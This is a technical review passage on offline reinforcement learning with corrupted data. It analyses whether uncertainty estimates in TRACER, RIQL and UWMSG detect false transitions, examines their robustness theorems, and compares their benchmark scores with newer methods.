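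### Whether TRACER recovers the clean values

Yang and colleagues say that TRACER captures the uncertainty that corruption causes and reduces the influence of corrupted data. They don't quite claim that it recovers the action values that clean data would have given. Other methods try to repair the data. Xu and Chen cite ADG, which uses a diffusion model to recover a clean dataset before training, and *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* introduces the Robust Decision Transformer, which corrects the data repeatedly during training. TRACER never replaces recorded data with its predictions. Its Bellman targets use the recorded reward and next state, and its policy copies the recorded action.

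The observation model trains on the corrupted records, so its predictions aren't necessarily clean either. Yang and colleagues say its purpose is to estimate the corrupted distributions of states, actions and rewards. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence makes this worse. Suppose the true reward in some situation is always close to 1, but 30 percent of the records have been replaced with random numbers between −30 and 30. The original direction of the divergence strongly penalizes a prediction that puts probability where there are few records. The best Gaussian would then fit the rewards near 1 and give little probability to the scattered false ones. The reversed direction penalizes a prediction that gives very little probability to any of the records, so the best Gaussian has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 9.5.

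The Huber loss partly undoes this. With a threshold of 0.1, it moves the predicted mean back to within 0.01 of the true reward, because the false rewards on either side almost balance. The observation model can therefore estimate the clean element well when errors are random and surrounded by many similar correct records, but not when adversarial errors all shift values in the same direction and outnumber the correct records nearby. The model also receives $D$ as an input, so if $D$ already reflects a false reward, the model can partly recover that reward from it.

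An accurate prediction doesn't directly correct the action value. In the running example, the recorded reward is −17 instead of 1, so the target is 29.53 instead of 47.53. Suppose the observation model correctly predicts a reward of 1, and the action-value network has learned 29.53 for the recorded reward and 47.53 for the predicted one. The second loss then moves one value towards the other. In the paper's notation, the value for the recorded elements is the fixed reference, so the loss lowers the correct 47.53 towards the false 29.53. A low entropy weight would limit the harm, but only if the distribution at the false record is wide compared with the mean value.

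A more modest explanation of TRACER's benefit is that the second loss smooths the action values by discouraging sharp changes when a plausible alternative replaces the state, action or reward. A smoother function is harder to fit to an isolated false record. This explanation doesn't require the observation model to identify which records are false, but no experiment has tested it.

### What the robustness theorem covers

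Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far corruption can shift the values of the learned policy. Let $q^{\pi}$ and $q^{\tilde\pi}$ be the value distributions of the policies from clean and corrupted data. Write $\rho(x)=\sqrt{1-e^{-x}}$, which rises from 0 towards 1 as $x$ grows, and $C=2Mr_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The theorem then states that

$$W_1(q^{\pi},q^{\tilde\pi})\le C\,\left[\rho(M\zeta/n)+\rho(\epsilon_1)+\rho(\epsilon_2)\right].$$

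$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $n$ is the number of transitions in the dataset, and $M$ measures how well the data cover what the policies do. The cumulative corruption $\zeta$ here includes shifts in the Bellman targets and changes in how often each action appears, so it covers all four elements. The last two terms measure how accurately the policy imitates its weighted targets on clean data and on corrupted data.

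The theorem has no term for the observation model, the entropy weight, the ensemble or any error in the learned distributions. Its proof defines the policies by IQL's imitation rule and takes the optimal values as given, so it would apply equally to IQL and RIQL. At an early step, the proof also replaces each random return with its expected value, which removes what Yang and colleagues call the main difference, TRACER's use of value distributions. The theorem supports the view of RIQL's developers (a different Yang and colleagues) that supervised policy learning is the key to IQL's robustness. It does not show whether TRACER's Bayesian part adds to that robustness.

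The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and nonnegative rewards, all values lie between 0 and $100\,r_{\max}$, so two value distributions can differ by at most $100\,r_{\max}$. The factor in front of the bracket is at least $20{,}000\,r_{\max}$. Even with perfect coverage and perfect imitation, the theorem improves on the $100\,r_{\max}$ limit only if $\zeta/n$ is below 0.000025, and the corruption in the benchmark is far greater.

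### Ablations, settings and limitations

Evidence for the Bayesian part therefore has to come from experiments. In one ablation, Yang and colleagues removed the entropy weight and trained on Walker2d and HalfCheetah under random and adversarial corruption of all four elements. They report better performance with the weight. Nothing else changed, so the comparison isolates the weight's effect, but it doesn't show why the weight helps. Because $1/e^H$ is normally below 1, it also shrinks the observation and stability losses overall. A comparison with a constant factor of the same average size would have shown whether varying the weight between transitions matters.

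The other ablation compares TRACER with DRIQL, a version of RIQL that uses distributions of returns instead of single values but has no observation model. On Walker2d with random simultaneous corruption, TRACER scored higher over four seeds. This is the most direct evidence that the additional losses help, and it shows that the gain over RIQL doesn't come from value distributions alone. But the ablation covers only one robot and one kind of corruption, and it used a Huber threshold of 1 for all the methods, whereas TRACER's main result in that setting used 0.1. Because DRIQL lacks both new losses, the comparison also can't show whether the gain comes from inference about the record or from simple smoothing. Replacing the predicted elements with random changes of the same size would test that.

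TRACER's hyperparameters vary less than RIQL's. It always uses five networks and 32 quantile levels, and its Huber threshold is 0.1 in 26 of the 31 listed settings. Yang and colleagues say they took the ensemble size, the quantile $\alpha$ and the threshold from RIQL for the tests with a single corrupted element, but their tables match RIQL's published values in only 5 of those 24 settings. A direct comparison between the two methods therefore reflects differences in hyperparameters as well as design.

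The extra networks and samples roughly double the training time. After adjusting for hardware differences, Yang and colleagues estimate that TRACER takes 19.4 seconds per 1,000 steps on Hopper, compared with 9.2 for RIQL. A full run on one of the three robots took an average of 40.6 hours on consumer graphics cards.

TRACER's main stated limitation is that its performance still drops as more of the dataset is corrupted. With simultaneous corruption on Hopper, its score fell from 79.6 at a corruption rate of 0.1 to 19.7 at 0.5, where about 94 percent of transitions have at least one altered element. The TRACER paper suggests that large language models might supply prior knowledge of what clean data looks like. It also calls for tests on more realistic corruption, such as errors in the human preference data used to train language models and attacks on safety-critical driving decisions.

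## When uncertainty identifies corrupted data and when it does not

UWMSG, RIQL and TRACER all rely on corrupted transitions being more uncertain than clean ones. This assumption is most explicit in TRACER, which aims to distinguish corrupted data from clean data and then reduce the corrupted data's influence. Two experiments have tested the assumption on data where the altered transitions were known. Both support it only on average, so some corrupted transitions may still be less uncertain than clean ones.

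### The direct evidence

Yang and colleagues, who developed RIQL, calculated its penalty, the ensemble mean minus the $\alpha$-quantile, separately for the corrupted and clean parts of a dataset. The penalty was larger for the corrupted part, and it grew when they added networks to the ensemble or lowered $\alpha$.

That growth isn't further evidence that RIQL detects corruption. If the predictions are Gaussian, the penalty is the ensemble's standard deviation times a factor that depends only on $\alpha$ and the number of networks. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for clean transitions and 2 for corrupted ones. With five networks, the penalties are 0.5 and 1.0 at $\alpha=0.25$, and 0.9 and 1.8 at $\alpha=0.1$. The ratio stays at two, but the difference grows from 0.5 to 0.9, so RIQL favors the clean transitions more strongly. If a clean and a corrupted action belong to the same state and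 have the same true value, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.1 reduces the corrupted action's imitation weight from 22 percent of the clean one's to 7 percent. A rare but correct transition with a standard deviation of 2 would have its weight reduced just as much.

Yang and colleagues tested TRACER on Walker2d and HalfCheetah with simultaneous corruption, using three seeds. They labelled the transitions as corrupted or clean and hid the labels from the learner. Every 50 epochs, they drew 500 batches, each with 32 corrupted and 32 clean transitions, and counted the batches in which the corrupted half had the higher average entropy. The count rose unevenly during training. Corrupted data also tended to have higher entropy when they switched the entropy weight off.

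The version without the weight is the cleaner test because the weighting itself could cause part of the difference in entropy between corrupted and clean data. When the weight is on, a high-entropy transition contributes less to the losses that stabilize its value, which may keep its entropy high.

When several elements are corrupted at once, it is also unclear which one raises the entropy. At a rate of 0.3, about two thirds of the corrupted transitions have an altered state or action. These transitions could have high entropy just because their state-action pairs are unusual, even if corrupted rewards and next states had no effect.

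### Why averages say little about single transitions

The TRACER paper calls its count a measure of accuracy, but averaging 32 values removes most of the variation between transitions. Suppose the entropies of clean and corrupted transitions both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the corrupted mean is 0.5 higher. The two distributions overlap heavily, but the difference between two averages of 32 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/32}=0.25$, so the corrupted average is higher in 98 percent of batches.

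| Gap between the means (standard deviations) | Corrupted average is higher, 32 against 32 | Corrupted transition is higher, one against one | Transitions on the correct side of a cutoff halfway between the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 75% | 55% | 53% |
| 0.32 | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| 0.50 | 98% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.77 | 99.9% | 71% | 65% |
| 2.00 | 100% | 92% | 84% |

A nearly perfect count can therefore occur whether detection of individual transitions is poor or good. With a gap of 0.5 and a corruption rate of 30 percent, the halfway cutoff would flag 46 percent of the dataset, and 61 percent of the flagged transitions would be clean.

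A few extreme values can have the same effect. Suppose nine in ten corrupted transitions have the same entropies as clean ones, and the other tenth have entropies 20 standard deviations higher. About 97 percent of batches would contain at least one of these outliers, and the corrupted transitions would have a higher average entropy than the clean ones in about 98 percent of batches. Entropy still wouldn't distinguish most corrupted transitions from clean ones. Such outliers are plausible because dynamics corruption gives the Bellman targets heavy tails.

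Noisy-label detection, which looks for wrong labels in supervised-learning datasets, uses a stricter standard. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) scores each detector on whether it correctly classifies individual samples as mislabeled or clean, with no prior information about which labels are wrong. Running the same test on TRACER's entropy or RIQL's penalty for each corrupted element would show how well they identify corrupted transitions.

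Weighting can work with a weaker signal than filtering needs. If each transition were weighted by $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is its entropy, and the entropy gap between corrupted and clean transitions were 0.5, corrupted transitions would get 61 percent of the average weight of clean ones. Their share of the total weight would fall from 30 to 21 percent. But the weights would also vary so widely among clean transitions that a weighted average over them would be only as precise as an equally weighted average over 37 percent as many.

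Estimating disagreement from a few networks adds further noise. The standard deviation of ten independent Gaussian predictions has a typical error of about 24 percent, and UWMSG squares it, which roughly doubles the relative error. Yang and colleagues found UWMSG less robust than RIQL and speculate that UWMSG's explicit uncertainty estimate is unstable.

### Altered inputs and altered targets

The recorded reward and next state affect ensemble disagreement at a recorded state and action only through training. In the linear case that Ye and colleagues use to justify UWMSG, they have no effect, because the variance of the predictions depends only on the recorded states and actions. Replacing every reward in the dataset would therefore leave the weight on every sample unchanged.

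Corrupted observations and actions are easier to detect because they change the networks' inputs. Walker2d's state has 17 coordinates, and shifting each by a random amount of up to one standard deviation moves the state by about 2.4 standard deviations in total. The shifted state often has few other records near it, and networks tend to disagree in such regions.

When a reward or next state is false, the networks can disagree only by fitting the false target differently. They may fit an isolated error to different degrees, which would raise disagreement there. But Chenreddy and Delage point out that when an ensemble trains on a shared target, nothing in the loss stops all its members from converging on the same prediction. They suggest early stopping or added terms that keep the predictions spread out. RIQL's networks also share a target, so their disagreement may depend on how long they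 have trained.

### Errors that every network learns

Suppose 100 similar transitions should all have a target of 50, but a badly calibrated sensor lowers every reward by 5. All the networks learn 45. Their disagreement is as low as it would be on clean data, and TRACER's distribution is just as narrow. RIQL's quantile and Huber loss don't help either, because there is no outlier to discount.

If the fault affects only 70 of the 100 transitions and lowers their targets to 20, the squared loss gives a prediction of 29 and the median is 20. The ensemble may again agree on the wrong value. TRACER's entropy would rise because the targets conflict, but if the network can't tell the transitions apart, the 30 correct ones get the same high entropy as the 70 corrupted ones and look equally suspect.

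UWMSG computes a separate target for each network. This helps it detect some false next states, but not false rewards, which shift every target equally. Suppose five networks assign a false next state values of 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70. Their targets then have a standard deviation of 21, and UWMSG reduces the transition's weight. If the false next state is familiar and the networks assign it values of 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31, the standard deviation is 0.6 and the transition keeps its full weight.

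### Correct transitions that seem suspicious

Conversely, correct data can have high uncertainty because it is rare. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records of an ordinary action worth 50 and four correct records of a better action worth 55. The networks' mean predictions are correct, but their disagreement is 0.5 for the ordinary action and 10 for the better one. At $\alpha=0.1$, RIQL would value the actions at about 49.6 and 46, respectively, so its policy would favour the worse action.

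With $\mu=0.5$, UWMSG would give each of the four records a weight of 1/25. If the Q-networks also can't fully separate them from 16 nearby records with values of 50, the prediction for the better action drops from 51 to 50.05, losing nearly all the information about that action.

The same ambiguity appears in image classification. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracked the entropy of a classifier's predictions during training. Entropy usually fell steadily for correctly labelled images and often stayed high for mislabelled ones. But it could also stay high for difficult, correctly labelled images, which are valuable for training. The method therefore also tracks whether the predictions agree with the recorded label over time.

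UWMSG clips its weights so that no transition falls below 1/100 of full weight. This keeps rare data in the regression, including rare corrupted data.

The theory handles rare data by assuming coverage. Its weaker condition requires the dataset to cover only the states and actions of the best policy. If these are common, down-weighting rare data does little harm. In medium-replay data, however, the most skilled behaviour probably comes from late in the training run and may be a small part of the dataset. Uniform coverage would remove the problem, but with moderate corruption it also makes all the theoretical weights equal to 1, so corrupted data are not down-weighted either.

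When outcomes are random, TRACER can give correct data less weight than corrupted data, even if data is plentiful. Suppose an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The quantiles span a range of 10, so TRACER's formula gives an entropy of 1.08 and a weight of 0.34 before normalization. If another action always gives a reward of 5 but a fault records 3 every time, its entropy is zero and its weight is 1.

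Ensemble disagreement avoids this mistake when records are plentiful, but the deterministic robot tasks don't test the difference.

### An adversary that keeps disagreement low

The benchmark's adversary searches for the changes with the lowest estimated value and doesn't try to avoid disagreement among the networks. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for harmful changes that leave the networks in agreement.

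Suppose the true next state is worth 50, and the attacker can replace it with either of two states. The first is worth 10 and has an ensemble disagreement of 15, and the second is worth 20 and has a disagreement of 0.5. The benchmark's adversary would choose the first, which lowers the target by 39.6. If the disagreement passes fully through UWMSG's separate targets and $\mu=0.5$, the transition's weight falls to about 1/55. The second state lowers the target by only 29.7, but the transition keeps its full weight, so its initial pull on the Q-networks is about 41 times as strong.

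An attacker could also alter many similar transitions in the same way, so that the networks all learn the same false value. Reversing the sign of every reward in one region of the data would do this, without any search for effective changes. The benchmark's adversarial results therefore don't show how these methods would perform against an attacker who targets their uncertainty estimates.

### Limiting influence without detection

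These objections don't refute Ye and colleagues' theory, in which the learner can't identify false transitions. The weights limit the influence of any transition that has little support from the rest of the data.

This means an attacker must corrupt the data more to gain more influence. Lowering the average target of four isolated records by 5 adds only 20 units of cumulative corruption, but those records may have little weight. Doing the same to 1,000 similar records adds 5,000 units. The networks would then agree on the false value, so their disagreement would not reveal the corruption, but the theorem already accounts for this damage through $\zeta$.

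Like the guarantee, this argument holds only if the total corruption is small compared with the dataset. When a fixed share of transitions is false, the attacker can alter enough of them to affect well-supported regions too. The argument therefore does not explain UWMSG's gains in such experiments, which could come from partial detection or more stable training.

RIQL and TRACER lack this theoretical defence because their robustness theorems don't cover the quantile or the entropy weight. The RIQL and TRACER papers justify these choices on the grounds that corrupted data has higher uncertainty, so the missing evidence about single transitions matters more for these two methods.

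### What noisy-label detectors could add

Most detectors of wrong labels use the recorded label, which ensemble disagreement leaves out. As *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) explains, they give a trust score to each pair of an input and its recorded label. The simplest detector uses the model's loss on that pair. In the running example, the false reward lowers IQL's target from 47.53 to 29.53. If five networks all predict about 47.5, they barely disagree, but their error of about 18 is easy to notice.

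This works only until the networks fit the false target. Large networks can memorize wrong labels, and then both the error and the disagreement are small. One solution is to check each record with a model that was not trained on it. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) includes such out-of-fold predictions among its eight detectors. Another compares each label with a prediction from the record's 15 nearest neighbours. The detectors rely on different assumptions about what a wrong label looks like, so one may catch errors that another misses.

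These methods don't transfer directly to Bellman targets, because a label in a fixed dataset stays the same while a target changes as the Q-networks learn. Early in training, a correct transition can have a large error because information about later rewards hasn't reached it yet. Rewards and next states are fixed, however, so one could train separate models to predict them from the state and action, then compare each record with the predictions of models that weren't trained on it. That would probably catch isolated errors, but not consistent ones, which the models would also learn. Corrupted states and actions are harder to detect because the input itself is wrong.

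Even simpler checks might work on the benchmark's own corruption. If true rewards lay between 0 and 5, a range check would catch 92 percent of the random replacements between −30 and 30. The dataset also stores most states twice, so if the transitions are still in order, a mismatch between the two copies shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. A real faulty sensor would probably write the same wrong reading into both copies, so this check would miss it.

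## How the methods compare on the same corrupted datasets

A method can produce good policies even if its uncertainty estimate is a poor detector, so UWMSG, RIQL and TRACER also need a direct comparison of their policies. Yang and colleagues ran the broadest one when they introduced TRACER. They used the corruption benchmark's medium-replay datasets for three robots, with a corruption rate of 0.3, a scale of 1 and four random seeds. In the table, the columns for one corrupted element average 12 settings each, and the column for simultaneous corruption averages six, half random and half adversarial. The training times are for Hopper.

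| Method | One element, random | One element, adversarial | Simultaneous | Seconds per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 23.7 | 20.5 | 16.0 | 3.8 |
| IQL | 43.6 | 33.1 | 18.3 | 8.7 |
| MSG | 17.0 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| UWMSG | 27.5 | 17.5 | 7.1 | not reported |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 56.2 | 20.3 | 9.2 |
| TRACER | 61.1 | 58.1 | 24.5 | 19.4 |

RIQL and TRACER score far higher than the other methods when only one element is corrupted. RIQL loses 17 percent of its clean score under random corruption and 22 percent under adversarial corruption. UWMSG improves on MSG in these tests, but behavior cloning beats it in two of the three columns. With all four elements corrupted, every method does badly, and UWMSG's weights don't improve on MSG.

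Most of the table's figures for single elements reuse earlier measurements. The scores for behavior cloning, EDAC, MSG, CQL, IQL and RIQL match those already published by RIQL's developers, Yang and colleagues. Only the UWMSG and TRACER columns differ, so the table combines runs by two teams. Reusing published baselines is common, but it makes small differences hard to interpret. When Xu and Chen reran RIQL from its public code, it scored 44.1 on Hopper with randomly corrupted observations, compared with the published 62.4, and 41.9 on Walker2d with adversarially corrupted observations, compared with 70.0. The other four reruns with corrupted observations came within 3 points of the published scores.

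### UWMSG in two further tests

The RIQL and TRACER teams have both run UWMSG on the benchmark. The RIQL team's test isn't independent, because Rui Yang and Tong Zhang worked on both RIQL and UWMSG. The TRACER team shares no members with the RIQL team (its first author is a different Rui Yang). Each score below is an average over the three robots, and the MSG scores come from the RIQL team.

| Corrupted element | MSG, random | UWMSG, random (RIQL team) | UWMSG, random (TRACER team) | MSG, adversarial | UWMSG, adversarial (RIQL team) | UWMSG, adversarial (TRACER team) |
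|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Action | 38.3 | 65.7 | 47.0 | 21.9 | 26.9 | 23.3 |
| Reward | 20.3 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 26.6 | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Dynamics | 7.2 | 9.6 | 3.1 | −0.3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

The weights clearly help with random rewards, where UWMSG scored more than twice as high as MSG in both teams' tests. This agrees with the original experiment by Ye and colleagues. All three papers used the same dataset, rate and scale only for random reward corruption on Walker2d. In that setting, UWMSG scored 65.9 and 62.0 in the two benchmark tests, and its return in the original experiment converts to a normalized score of about 48, compared with 12 for MSG.

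The results for UWMSG under random dynamics corruption disagree. In the original experiment, its returns convert to about 50 on Walker2d and 66 on Hopper, but the TRACER team measured 0.2 and 6.1, and the RIQL team 6.5 and 18.7. The most obvious difference is the strength of the corruption. Ye and colleagues altered 10 percent of the next states on these two robots by up to half a standard deviation, while the benchmark alters 30 percent by up to one standard deviation. Measured as rate times scale, the benchmark's corruption is six times as strong.

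Milder corruption can't explain the results on HalfCheetah, however. Ye and colleagues corrupted the dynamics there adversarially at the same rate as the benchmark and at a slightly larger scale, yet UWMSG's return converts to about 36, compared with 5.0 and 10.9 in the later tests. They used the "medium" dataset, which has about five times as many transitions as medium-replay. Their adversary attacked a pretrained MSG agent with 10 gradient steps, while the benchmark's attacks an EDAC agent with 100. Tuning may matter too, since Ye and colleagues chose the uncertainty ratio $\mu$ for each setting, and the TRACER paper doesn't list the values it used for UWMSG.

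The fall from 7.2 to 3.1 under random dynamics corruption is weak evidence that weighting does harm, because the MSG and UWMSG scores come from different teams. The RIQL team ran both methods and found a small gain from weighting. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the weights help little against strong dynamics corruption.

One possible reason is that disagreement about false next states passes back through UWMSG's separate targets and pushes most of the dataset to the minimum weight. The weights would then be nearly equal and no longer favour correct transitions. With false rewards, the weights can stay uneven and limit the influence of isolated records. The distribution of UWMSG's weights would test this explanation, but nobody has published it.

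### TRACER's lead over RIQL

When one element of the data is corrupted, TRACER beats RIQL by an average of about one point under random corruption and two under adversarial corruption. The TRACER paper reports 18 wins in 24 settings, but two of those are ties, leaving 16 wins and 6 losses. Hopper with adversarial observations, where TRACER scores 64.5 and RIQL 50.8, accounts for 60 percent of the adversarial lead. RIQL's scores can differ between teams' reruns by much more than either average lead.

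| Corrupted element | RIQL, random | TRACER, random | RIQL, adversarial | TRACER, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 39.4 | 43.2 | 52.2 | 57.1 |
| Action | 72.7 | 74.1 | 53.8 | 56.6 |
| Reward | 70.5 | 70.4 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Dynamics | 57.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 53.8 |

TRACER outperforms RIQL only when observations or actions are corrupted. Its lack of advantage on corrupted dynamics fits its design, because a false next state enters its Bellman target just as it enters RIQL's. The tie on corrupted rewards is less expected, since TRACER's observation model predicts rewards as well as states and actions.

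Tuning could change the ranking. In the TRACER paper, adjusting only the Huber threshold raised the method's Hopper score from 49.8 to 53.8 under random dynamics corruption and from 64.3 to 71.7 under adversarial reward corruption. TRACER then beat RIQL in seven of the eight Hopper settings instead of five. But the tuned scores are averages over only two seeds, and RIQL had already been tuned for each setting.

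TRACER's lead is larger under simultaneous corruption, at 4.3 points (21 percent). TRACER scores highest in all six settings, though by very different margins.

| Simultaneous corruption | IQL | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 24.8 ± 0.6 | 29.9 ± 1.0 | 33.0 ± 0.4 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial | 11.1 ± 0.5 | 17.9 ± 1.4 | 19.7 ± 2.8 |
| Walker2d, random | 12.4 ± 2.0 | 17.4 ± 3.0 | 23.6 ± 2.3 |
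| Walker2d, adversarial | 16.6 ± 2.7 | 9.2 ± 1.4 | 17.2 ± 1.6 |
| Hopper, random | 25.3 ± 15.3 | 22.5 ± 10.0 | 28.8 ± 7.1 |
| Hopper, adversarial | 19.6 ± 1.1 | 24.7 ± 6.2 | 24.8 ± 7.1 |

The TRACER paper labels the ± values as standard errors. If that label is correct, TRACER's average lead over RIQL is only about 1.6 times the standard error of that lead, and the lead is clear in just two settings, HalfCheetah with random corruption and Walker2d with adversarial corruption. In the Walker2d setting, RIQL scored unusually low, and plain IQL scored within a point of TRACER. The paper also doesn't list RIQL's hyperparameters for simultaneous corruption, so it is hard to judge whether RIQL was well tuned.

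### Other corruption rates and tasks

The TRACER paper also compares the two methods on Hopper at different rates of random simultaneous corruption. At a rate of 0.1, TRACER scored 79.6 and RIQL 43.9. At 0.2, TRACER scored 64.0 and RIQL 55.9, and from 0.3 to 0.5 TRACER led by 4 to 6 points. RIQL did better at 0.2 than at 0.1, which suggests that noise or poor settings lowered its score at 0.1 and exaggerated TRACER's lead there.

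TRACER's largest leads are on other datasets. With random simultaneous corruption on medium-expert data, it scored 47.0 on Walker2d and 55.5 on Hopper, compared with 23.6 and 3.9 for RIQL. The gap on Hopper is far larger than the reported errors. RIQL normally does well on medium-expert data when only one element is corrupted, averaging 95.3 over the three robots, compared with 81.5 for IQL.

In AntMaze, TRACER scored 7.5 and 6.6 on two medium-sized mazes with simultaneous corruption, while IQL and RIQL scored zero. TRACER's lead is of little practical use, since the robot still fails to reach the goal in more than nine of ten attempts. With only one element corrupted, RIQL averaged 34.5 over four mazes and IQL averaged 19.4.

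RIQL is weak against strong adversarial action corruption. When its developers doubled the corruption scale, its score fell from 66.1 to 7.9 on Walker2d and from 63.6 to 23.8 on Hopper. Under random action corruption at the doubled scale, it scored 82.9 on Walker2d and 92.7 on Hopper.

The only test outside these simulated robots and mazes uses CARLA, a driving simulator where the agent must follow a lane. The TRACER paper compares TRACER with IQL and RIQL over four seeds, with all four elements corrupted at random. TRACER did best, but the result appears only in a chart. Training took 51 hours.

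At the speeds in the first table, a full run of three million steps takes about 8 hours with RIQL and 16 with TRACER. The extra time brings almost no improvement on average when only one element is corrupted, but it is easier to justify when several may be.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods don't use Bellman targets. The decision transformer, which predicts actions from a sequence of past states, was already competitive in the RIQL team's tests without protection against corruption. It averaged 46.0 under random corruption and 42.7 under adversarial corruption, well above UWMSG. With randomly corrupted observations, it scored 51.1, ahead of both RIQL and TRACER, probably because it can use earlier states when the current one is wrong. It scored only 20.7 with randomly corrupted actions. It took 28.9 seconds per 1,000 steps.

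The Robust Decision Transformer (ICLR 2025) is designed for datasets that are both small and corrupted, and adds three protections. During training, it randomly drops parts of the encoded input so that the network relies less on any one element. It also gives less weight to recorded actions and rewards that differ greatly from its predictions, and later replaces those that differ most with the predictions. This check uses the recorded value itself, which ensemble disagreement does not.

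*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead repairs the dataset before any policy training. It uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. The first trains on short stretches of each episode, with so much noise added that clean and corrupted entries look almost alike. It then estimates the noise in each original entry, and entries with high estimates count as corrupted. A second model trains on the remaining entries and reconstructs the corrupted ones from their neighbours in time. Any offline method can then use the repaired data.

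Liu and colleagues also simulated perfect detection by removing every corrupted sample and training CQL, IQL, RIQL and both decision transformers on the rest. The methods didn't fully recover their clean performance, especially with a tenth of the data, and the decision transformers failed on the broken sequences. Repairing the data worked about as well as perfect filtering for CQL, IQL and RIQL, and much better for the transformers. So even if an uncertainty measure identified every corrupted transition, discarding them would not fully restore performance.

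Xu and Chen's sharpness-aware training changes only the optimizer. At each step, it moves the value network's weights in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. The table shows average scores over three robots and two kinds of corruption: observations alone, and a mixture of observations, actions and rewards.

| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
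|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 22.5 |
| IQL with sharpness-aware training | 44.4 | 36.0 |
| RIQL | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| RIQL with sharpness-aware training | 39.5 | 40.1 |

With the new optimizer, IQL's score improved in all 12 settings, but RIQL's fell in 4 of its 12, including from 60.4 to 49.8 on Hopper with the adversarial mixture. Xu and Chen nevertheless describe the improvement as consistent. Under random corruption, IQL with the new optimizer beat RIQL with it, so RIQL's larger ensemble gave no advantage in these tests. They did not include dynamics corruption.

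*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tests a different kind of fault by replacing 20 to 40 percent of the actions with random ones during data collection for a robot-arm task and a maze task. Its method, DriftQL, did best at every noise level on the arm task. In the maze, ReBRAC did better at the lower levels and DriftQL did better at 40 percent. If the robot carried out the random actions, the records are accurate accounts of poor behaviour, so these results provide little evidence about how the methods handle false records.

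These studies don't show whether ensemble methods still lead. Liu and colleagues, like Xu and Chen, test against RIQL but not against TRACER or UWMSG. He and colleagues use RIQL as a starting point for further online learning, with 30 percent corruption in the offline data and 50 percent in the online data. The corrupted elements also differ between studies. Liu and colleagues store each state only once, so they have no separate dynamics corruption, and their "full-element" setting covers three elements instead of four. Comparing their scores with TRACER's would require new runs on identical data.
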